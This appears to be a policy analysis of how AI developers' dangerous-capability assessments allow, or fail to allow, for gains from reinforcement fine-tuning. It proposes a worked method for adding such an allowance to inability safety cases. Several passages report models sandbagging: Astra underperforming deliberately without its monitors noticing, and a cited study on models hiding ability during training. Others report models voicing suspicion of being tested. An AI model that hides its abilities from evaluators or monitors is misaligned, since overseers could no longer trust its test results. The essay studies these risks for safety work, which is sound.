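A third experiment, described in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), applied reinforcement learning to a security model with 8 billion parameters. Scores rose by 5.8 and 9.7 percentage points on two tests of security threat analysis. The training mixed security with mathematics and instruction-following, and the tests measure analysis, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

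These results don't contradict the gpt-oss study. An agent with little training on long tasks can improve quickly, but OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on them. Most models that outsiders would choose in late 2026 have also had a lot of this training, though a large number of well-chosen exercises on the particular dangerous task might still help more than 264 did.

*Exploration Hacking* (2026), which simulated the study's biology set-up, adds that failed training strengthens a safety case only if the model isn't deliberately hiding its ability during training.

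### What has changed since August 2025

Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models were well below High in security, but OpenAI's own scores soon made that out of date. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI attributed the improvement particularly to models working on their own for longer. That fits the diagnosis that gpt-oss failed mainly at managing long tasks. It also suggests that a better starting model can add far more than a small round of security training. However, both scores come from closed models and don't separate the effect of the model from that of its tools.

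By August 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in security. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retested GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security researchers, and found that it was also High, below the next level, Critical. OpenAI was testing its own specialised product, so it measured what that version could do and didn't try to find the most dangerous version an outsider could make. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI says that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

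Outsiders can't retrain those models unless OpenAI offers the service, so the advances in open-weight models matter more for RFT. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

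TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2, which the two agencies considered the most capable open-weight model in security as of June, reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. The later steps are harder, so these averages understate the gap. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

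Scores on OpenAI's ranges and the agencies' simulation aren't directly comparable because the tests differ. Still, there was little to reinforce on the ranges in the gpt-oss study, because no model completed any of them without help. An attacker who starts from Kimi K3 would have some complete successes to reinforce, so the same training budget might bring much larger gains than it did in August 2025. A developer would have to repeat the test on the newer model to rule that out.

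## How other published assessments and rules treat reinforcement learning

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on dangerous tasks because it was about to publish the model's weights. For closed models, developers mostly use a method that takes fewer resources. They test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. They give it tools and careful prompts, then compare its scores with a threshold. Developers and their critics disagree about whether this method accounts for capabilities customers could add through reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT).

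### What the companies' frameworks promise

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has one. Several mention fine-tuning, but with different conditions.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of a model fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, with no safeguards in place. The second version, from April 2025, asks evaluators to approximate the full ability an attacker could extract. They should use the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolding. The effort depends on the access outsiders will have, and OpenAI gives the example of fine-tuning a model whose weights it plans to release. The test of gpt-oss follows that example, but the example doesn't settle the harder case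 of a closed model that customers can train through a hosted service.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required evaluators to assume that someone might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights, and to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Anthropic promised at least basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. This fine-tuning makes a model cooperative but gives it no practice at the dangerous task. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

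The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aims to give models scaffolding and "other augmentations" so that the tests also reflect the systems people are likely to build with the models. A model tuned with RFT could count as one of those systems, but the framework doesn't single out reinforcement learning.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several ways of bringing out the model's abilities, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It calls the results "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and lists fine-tuning among the things that could produce more capability. It doesn't estimate how much more, and its capability assessment describes no training on dangerous tasks.

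This omission matters little in computer security, because OpenAI rates Astra at its highest level, Critical, and relies on safeguards rather than arguing that the model lacks dangerous abilities. OpenAI also treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry. It still claims that Astra lacks the abilities that would make it Critical in biology or High in AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's adjustment for refusals does not account for possible gains from further training. One biology test has 60 multiple-choice questions about unwritten laboratory know-how. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.33%) and refused many others. OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 54 (90%), above the expert threshold of 80%. This is a generous estimate of what Astra would score if it never refused. The other six answers still count as wrong, although further training might correct some of them.

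Counting refusals as successes didn't change the outcome on a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols. Astra was credited with 49 of the 108 questions (45.37%) and needed ten more to cross the 54% threshold. OpenAI already treats Astra as High in biology, so crossing it wouldn't change the model's rating. But if a model's rating did depend on such a margin, a small gain from training would be enough to overturn it.

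For the Critical level, OpenAI uses four prediction tasks from laboratory biology and reports scores for a helpful-only model on three of them. On predicting how mutations affect a well-studied human protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only model 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On a task about how viruses and bacteria evolve together, where lower scores are better, they scored 13.13 and 12.58, against a threshold of 9.40. The third task also showed little difference between the two models. Astra therefore falls short because it lacks skill at the tasks, not because it refuses, and using a helpful-only model doesn't add that skill.

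A program scores these tasks against laboratory measurements, so a developer could measure how much training on similar harmless problems raises the scores. OpenAI reports no such experiment. A large gain wouldn't prove that the model could help create a new biological threat, since OpenAI describes the protein task as more constrained than open-ended design, but it would show how much of the model's apparent distance from the threshold remains after such training. OpenAI set its thresholds provisionally, partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to revise them.

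In one of OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement, Astra fine-tunes another model. It gets a small open-weight base model, one graphics processor and five hours to improve the base model's score on a benchmark, and it chooses the data and the training method, which can include reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses the test to judge whether Astra could speed up the company's research. The result also matters outside OpenAI, because the better a publicly available model is at this work, the less expertise someone needs to run RFT on an open-weight model.

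### Claude Mythos 5.1 and its successors

In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use. Mythos lacks Fable's safeguards, so Anthropic uses it to measure underlying ability. Refusals still affected some tests, so Anthropic took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

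Anthropic sorts chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model at the lower level, CB-1, can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it has reached that level. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 can't do this, which is an inability claim.

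It gives four reasons: weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration (the model's sense of how far to trust its own figures) and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The evidence comes mostly from people working with the model. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 for how much it helped them, and no expert has yet scored a model at the level of a world-leading specialist.

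RFT would probably reduce some of these weaknesses more than others. Nobody has a quick, reliable way to score strategic judgement or the novelty of an idea. Calibration is easier to score, since a grader can compare a model's estimates with known values. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and yield figures that proved to be guesses. Training on ordinary laboratory calculations might reduce both. Anthropic's overview of its chemical and biological tests doesn't mention any such training.

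Anthropic also gives reasons to doubt that a helpful-only model shows the most a model can do. Its helpful-only model refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, although Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions. The model also presented over-optimistic plans and converged on the same design however people prompted it. Anthropic thinks such faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, removing the safety training may have made the model a worse assistant, and testers would underestimate what the ordinary model can do.

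Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. The executive summary again treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the same weaknesses. When Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only variant could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, the variant did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

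Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both models voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI has a related problem with Astra. When researchers pushed the model to underperform deliberately, it could do so without its monitors noticing. If a model held back during a test, careful prompting would not reveal its full ability. Training it on the task could, unless it also held back during training.

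### Open-weight releases

Wallace and colleagues cite the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples of the older approach of measuring refusals. In their own comparison, the rival open-weight models mostly refused one test, so they used jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and repeated sampling to get answers. They also tested Perplexity's Deep Research, which was apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much browsing and further work could add to an open model.

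The table compares these assessments. "Not stated" means that the part of the document named in the first column doesn't mention the point, though the developer may still have done the work.

| Model and part of the assessment | Version that rarely refuses | Training on dangerous tasks | Stated budget for that training | Whether customers can fine-tune it | Later training by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
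| GPT-6 Astra, capability assessment | Yes, for some biology tests | Not stated | Not stated | Not on OpenAI's public list for RFT | Says fine-tuning could raise scores, without mentioning customers |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, overview of chemical and biological tests | Yes, an earlier snapshot | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5, executive summary | Yes, for influence campaigns | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
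| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's worst-case study | Yes | Reinforcement learning in biology and security, and SFT in security | Assumes an attacker with a seven-figure compute budget | Yes, the weights are public | Yes, the study simulates it |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, as OpenAI tested them | No, jailbreaks instead | None | None | Yes, the weights are public | Says that the tests understate the worst case |

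Evaluators trained only one model in the table on dangerous tasks, and its developer was about to give up control of the weights.

### Laws and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet those duties. Anthropic lists the Code among the regimes its compliance framework covers.

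The Code's safety chapter asks for state-of-the-art elicitation, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and extra compute at inference. It says evaluators should at least match the elicitation that the relevant misusers could achieve, so the standard depends on the attacker. If the misusers in a developer's risk scenario could run RFT on the model, a developer that tried only better prompts would struggle to claim it had matched them. But the Code doesn't separate RFT from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a developer could argue that a closed model's misusers can't do either.

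The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also address when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with duties of its own. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Hardly any RFT job comes close. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, about a ninth of the threshold. For gpt-oss-120b, the threshold would be 700,000 GPU-hours, or $2.1 million at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. An attacker who spent $1 million on further training would use about 16% of the original compute.

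So a company could greatly improve a model at one narrow task without becoming responsible for assessing the result. The test measures how much compute a change used, which is a poor guide to how much a particular ability improved. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, a short run produced most of the gain. Unless the customer passes the threshold, the original developer's assessment may be the only one.

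California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mentions reinforcement learning in its definition of a frontier model. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. The law therefore treats reinforcement learning as part of building a model, but it doesn't count any training that customers might add.

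METR's guidelines for capability elicitation, from March 2024, distinguish real failures, which show a lack of ability, from spurious ones that modest further work could fix, such as a refusal or a misused tool. Under the guidelines, evaluators should remove the spurious failures and allow a margin for improvements that someone might make later. An evaluator can often recognise a refusal from the transcript, but it's harder to classify the failures of a model that solves a task once in fifty attempts, because RFT might make it succeed reliably.

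Governments also test models directly. UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 with CAISI and, according to Help Net Security, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, as did METR and Frontier Design. What outside testers can learn about RFT on closed models depends on their access. OpenAI gave SecureBio ordinary and helpful-only checkpoints of Astra and switched off its production filters for the capability tests. That access is enough to measure the model without refusals. SecureBio would also have needed to train the model to find out what training adds, and OpenAI doesn't report letting it do so.

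Some of these omissions may be deliberate. OpenAI keeps its detailed biological threat scenarios private because they could help attackers, and cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on such information hazards. The same concern could lead a developer to withhold the details of a training experiment, but it wouldn't prevent the developer from saying that it ran one.

### The case that general elicitation is enough

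Developers who test only a helpful-only model can point to how much reinforcement learning their models have already had. OpenAI uses it to train its reasoning models on far more tasks than a customer could collect. If broad training has already made a model good at planning, using tools and checking its work, a few hundred more tasks should change little. Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic shift in gpt-oss's general abilities for this reason, and their cybersecurity training did change little. In biology, they attributed the gain partly to the removal of refusals, which testers of a helpful-only model would also see, and partly to greater ability in the subject, which those testers could miss.

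A helpful-only model also gives a reasonable upper limit on what someone could get from a model by prompting alone, whether through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into parts that look harmless. At best, these methods produce the answers the model would have given if it never refused, so Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3 to estimate what such methods could achieve. The estimate could be somewhat low if the helpful-only version has the faults that Anthropic describes.

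A developer can also reply that customers can't train the model. OpenAI offers no public RFT service for Astra, so nobody outside the company can reinforce the model's occasional successes. On this view, an allowance for RFT would cover something that can't happen unless someone steals the weights.

OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and monitors for attempts to copy the weights out. Anthropic lists protection against theft among the reasons it considers catastrophic chemical and biological risk from Mythos 5.1 low, "but still not negligible". A group able to steal a leading model's weights would probably also have the money and skill to retrain it. The assumption that nobody can retrain the model would then fail, along with the classifiers and account checks that both companies rely on.

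The reply holds only while the company offers customers no training service, and OpenAI has sold RFT on a reasoning model before. A system card written before such a service opens wouldn't cover the copies customers make with it.

Outsiders can also train a different model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic is trying to defend Claude against it. Kim and colleagues found that distillation can transfer almost all of the gain from reinforcement learning. Someone could use a closed model's answers to strengthen an open-weight model and then run RFT on the result. Filters limit the answers they could collect on dangerous subjects, but they restrict answers on general reasoning and programming less. The closed model's developer might still call this a problem for whoever released the open weights.

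### The case for a separate test

Those who want a separate test argue that refusing less and performing better are different changes. Astra's biology scores support them, since the helpful-only model did about as well as the ordinary one and both fell well short. So does the way such models are made. Wallace and colleagues made their helpful-only gpt-oss with a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, aiming to leave its other abilities unchanged. They then trained it further to improve its skill in biology and security, and treated this as a second form of attack. They expected this further training to bring "targeted improvements in specific high-risk areas", even in a model with extensive earlier training.

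The evidence that narrow training can still add a lot comes mostly from weaker models. Yue and colleagues began with models that had received little or no reinforcement learning. The cheap gains reported in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* predate the current generation of agents and didn't come from reinforcement learning alone. The customers who reported gains from RFT on o4-mini did start with a reasoning model OpenAI had already trained heavily, but their tasks were harmless, and OpenAI chose which customers to publicise. Their results show at least that a developer's broad training can leave room for improvement on a narrow task.

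The gpt-oss study is evidence against this, but it had few security exercises that could teach the model much. It is reasonable evidence that a modest amount of extra practice adds little to a heavily trained model. It is much weaker evidence about what an outsider could achieve with thousands of well-chosen tasks, and no evidence about Astra or Mythos, which have different strengths and may occasionally succeed at tasks gpt-oss never solved.

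The disagreement is therefore about whether narrow training can still add much after broad reinforcement learning. A developer could test this on a closed model without publishing anything dangerous. It could pick several harmless skills that the model's general training hadn't targeted, run RFT on a helpful-only version for each, and report the gains. If heavily trained models gained little across these skills, general elicitation would look adequate for similar dangerous ones. A large gain on any of them would mean that a helpful-only score can be well below what a customer could reach.

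The answer doesn't affect Astra's security rating, because OpenAI already assumes the worst case there. It matters more for Anthropic's CB-2 finding, because that threshold concerns a well-resourced team, which could afford to train a model if it obtained the weights. The developer of an open-weight model can't point to the lack of a fine-tuning service, and a helpful-only score alone doesn't account for the further training that anyone with the money can do.

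## Allowing for reinforcement fine-tuning in an inability argument

A developer can allow for reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) by estimating how much it could raise a model's score on the dangerous tasks and adding that gain to the score before comparing it with the threshold. Existing work on safety cases allows for this step but doesn't explain how to do it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* calls inability arguments relatively well established but lists improvements made after release as an open question. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* says evaluators should either bring a model close to the limit of its ability or know how to extrapolate to that limit, and an allowance for RFT is one such extrapolation.

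The allowance fits easily into the template by Goemans and colleagues, which breaks a broad safety claim into narrower ones, attaches evidence to each, and lists "defeaters", or reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence. One of the narrower claims is that the evaluators brought out the model's abilities as fully as the risk requires. The developer could add another about what outsiders could achieve with further training.

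### The steps, with an invented example

Suppose a developer tests a model on security exercises and treats a score of 50% as dangerous. The model solves 20% of the exercises in one try and 45% at least once in 64 tries.

The developer begins by stating who could train the model and with what resources. Goemans and colleagues already describe each risk by an attacker, a method of attack and a target, so the developer only has to add the attacker's training budget, skill and access to the model. It could adapt a definition from the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code defines non-state attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This definition concerns attacks on the developer, such as stealing a model, but it is specific enough to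 budget a training run. In the example, the attacker is a criminal group with two engineers and $100,000.

Next, the developer decides whether the group can grade the task. A program can check security exercises, so the full allowance applies. For laboratory work, the developer would estimate the gain on the parts a computer can score and explain how much of that gain should carry over to the physical work.

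The developer then **estimates the gain** and **compares it with the margin**:

$$\text{margin left} = \text{threshold} - (\text{score} + \text{gain} + \text{error})$$

If RFT only sharpens what the model can already do, the 45% of exercises it solves within 64 tries is a rough ceiling on its single-try score after training. Training then adds at most 25 points, which cuts the apparent margin from 30 points to 5. A test of about 260 exercises would have a measurement error of 6 points at 95% confidence, and including that error brings the margin to 50 − (20 + 25 + 6) = −1. The developer can no longer claim that the model would stay below the threshold.

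The claim may still be true. If sampling error were the only uncertainty, there would be roughly a 5% chance that the true ceiling was 50% or higher. Goemans and colleagues point out that their template treats claims as either true or false, and suggest giving each one a probability. Here, a probability would be more informative than a verdict of "safe" or "not shown to be safe".

The developer also has to avoid allowing for the same improvements twice. Goemans and colleagues recommend low thresholds as protection against improvements that evaluators miss. If the developer had already lowered its threshold from 60% to 50% to allow for later training, subtracting the full gain from 50% would be too strict. Published frameworks don't always make clear which improvements they have already allowed for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one framework 25% for how it factors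 in post-training improvements. The reviewers could only infer what its "safety buffer" was for, and asked which improvements it covered and what forecasts supported its size.

Finally, the developer states **what would reopen the claim**, which depends partly on how it releases the model.

### Estimating the gain

**Sampling many times** is the simplest method because it needs no training, but the result depends on the number of tries. The table shows two models that both fit the example. One succeeds on 44% of its tries at 45 of every 100 exercises and never solves the rest. The other succeeds on half of its tries at 40 of every 100 exercises and on about one try in 735 at the remaining 60.

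| Tries at each exercise | 45 solved often, 55 never | 40 solved often, 60 very rarely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 32 | 45% | 43% |
| 64 | 45% | 45% |
| 128 | 45% | 50% |
| 256 | 45% | 58% |
| 1,024 | 45% | 85% |

A developer who stopped at 64 tries would estimate the same ceiling for both models. Zhai and colleagues propose checking how much each doubling of the number of tries adds. Going from 32 to 64 tries adds nothing for the first model but about 2 points for the second, which suggests that the second model's ceiling is higher. They make the same check for rounds of interaction with tools.

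The number of tries should reflect what the attacker can afford. If each rollout on a long security exercise costs $1, the criminal group's $100,000 would buy 200 tries at each of 500 training exercises. With 200 tries per exercise, the second model would solve 54% of the test exercises, so its ceiling would be above the threshold even before any allowance for error.

Developers' published tests often use far fewer tries. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the Code, cites results from five tries on some tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. If a model succeeds one time in twenty, five tries have only a 23% chance of including a success.

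Sampling the base model also misses any expansion in what it can solve after training. On the questions where Zhai and colleagues reported such an expansion, training added four percentage points to the share the base model could solve in 64 tries. The same gain here would put the ceiling at 49%.

**A trial RFT run** directly measures the effect of training. The developer needs separate tasks for training, deciding when to stop and the final test, or it will mistake memorised answers for skill. Wallace and colleagues, for example, used a public set of security exercises only to decide when to stop.

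Suppose the trial raises the example model from 20% to 34%. This shows that an attacker could reach 34%, but a better recipe, more exercises or a larger budget might raise the score further. Goemans and colleagues make a similar point about supervised fine-tuning. A state may have a private database of software flaws, so its training could work better than the evaluators' did. Of these methods, only a trial creates a more dangerous model, which the developer then has to protect. Wallace and colleagues did not release theirs.

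**Results from similar models** take the least work to obtain. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, training closed about 31% of the gap between the single-try score and the score in 256 tries on hard competition problems, and about 68% on an easier benchmark. The example model has a gap of 25 points, so the same proportions would raise its single-try score to between 28% and 37%. But the experiment used mathematics problems, a small model that had only been pretrained, and 256 tries instead of 64. Results like these can show that an estimate is implausible, but they are a weak basis for a safety claim.

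If the trained score is estimated at 37%, the example model keeps a 7-point margin after the allowance for error, but at 45% it keeps none. To support an inability claim, the developer should use the highest estimate it has no good reason to reject. It could justify a lower figure if several trial runs with different training recipes levelled off in the thirties, but a single run that reached 34% would not be enough.

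### How the release changes the allowance

**A closed model with no RFT service** needs no allowance as long as its weights stay secure, because outsiders can't train it. The example model would then keep its 30 points, less the measurement error. Clymer and colleagues call an argument that depends on secure weights a control argument, not an inability argument. It may be a good argument, but the developer has to support it with evidence about its security and about what would follow a theft, as well as test scores. For an attacker who steals the weights, the ceiling is 45% again.

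**A closed model with an RFT service** needs an allowance for what customers can do through the service. The developer knows which training methods, graders and budgets customers can use, so it can run the same jobs itself, which makes a trial run more informative here than in any other case. It can also limit the size of jobs, monitor customers' scores and withdraw a tuned copy. If customers can run only short jobs that raise the example model to 30%, the inability claim could hold for them but not for someone who steals the model.

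Both of these claims can rely partly on later correction. Goemans and colleagues ask for a revision protocol for updating the safety case and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. They note that this could fail because harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, or because a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. It helps to agree in advance that the developer must act at a set score below the threshold.

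**An open-weight model** has to stay below the threshold even under methods that nobody has invented yet, because the developer can't recall the copies. Clymer and colleagues call for a margin large enough that later advances are unlikely to make the model dangerous. There is no established way to size that margin. A developer could train a two-year-old open-weight model with today's best methods and compare the result with the best one possible at its release. If newer methods added 10 points, the developer could add at least 10 points to the allowance for the new model. The example model would fail because it has no margin left even under current methods.

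The developer of an open-weight model might instead argue that the model adds little to the danger from existing models. The Code allows a version of this argument. Companies can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than an accepted reference model on light benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The scores alone could mislead, because the two models in the table both score 20% but RFT could bring out far more capability in one than in the other. Comparing them at 64 tries wouldn't show this difference either.

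### When to reopen the claim

The Code requires companies to report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, or if the model's abilities change materially through further post-training, new tools or more computing power during use. Companies must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. For the example model, the developer could list these conditions:

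- The developer or a partner opens a fine-tuning service, or lets customers run larger jobs.
- A new training method takes a comparable model well past what it could solve in many tries beforehand.
- Someone publishes a large collection of exercises close to the dangerous task, or a grader for a task that had none.
- Training becomes cheap enough for the assumed attacker to afford ten times as many rollouts.
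- A customer's tuned copy scores 40% on the proxy tasks.
- Someone steals the weights.

The Code requires a company that deliberately changes a model to finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. It is less clear whether this covers opening an RFT service, since the developer's own copy stays the same. The Code's glossary favours a broad reading, because it counts versions fine-tuned for different purposes as versions of one model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a safety case covers deployment "in a given context", and a new service changes that context even if the model stays the same.

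Every condition on the list except those about services and theft also matters for an open-weight model. But the developer can respond only by warning people, helping them defend themselves and being more careful with its next release.

### Objections

Critics can object that a precise allowance for RFT is pointless because the proxy tasks may not track the harm. Goemans and colleagues accept that evaluators could be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly on, and that combined scores may not reflect real ability. Training on the proxies with RFT can also raise the score without making the model more useful to an attacker.

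That last error is on the safe side because it leads the developer to overestimate the danger. The proxies also only need to be informative when the model scores poorly. Wallace and colleagues say that a good score on their security tests wouldn't prove that a model is highly dangerous, but a poor one strongly suggests that it lacks skills an attack would need. This holds if the attack depends on those skills. If an attacker could take another route, a low score means little, even with an allowance for fine-tuning. To reduce the temptation to pick convenient tasks, Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case", the strongest argument that the system is dangerous. Those experts could also challenge the developer's assumptions about the attacker's budget and number of tries.

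Developers may object that a large allowance would make every inability argument fail. With enough tries, the second model in the table looks capable of almost everything. A standard that no useful model could meet would give developers no reason to test carefully.

Part of the reply is that the allowance is limited. It assumes an attacker with a stated budget, who can't make unlimited tries, and it is smaller where nobody can grade the task. Weak models would still pass. For example, a model that solved 1% of the exercises in one try and 4% in 64 would keep more than 40 points of margin. The models that failed would be those already close to the threshold, and an inability argument suits those models least.

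If the inability argument fails for a closed model, the developer can switch to a control argument and show that its monitoring, access rules and security would prevent the harm. Clymer and colleagues expected this switch anyway, and allowing for reinforcement fine-tuning would only make it happen sooner.

The objection is stronger for open-weight models. Publishing the weights rules out a control argument, and outsiders can train away refusals. If the inability argument fails too, the developer has to show that the release adds little to what attackers can already use, or keep the weights private. A developer whose business or research depends on open releases would lose a lot by withholding a model because of an uncertain estimate, so it has good reason to fund several trial runs before settling on an allowance.
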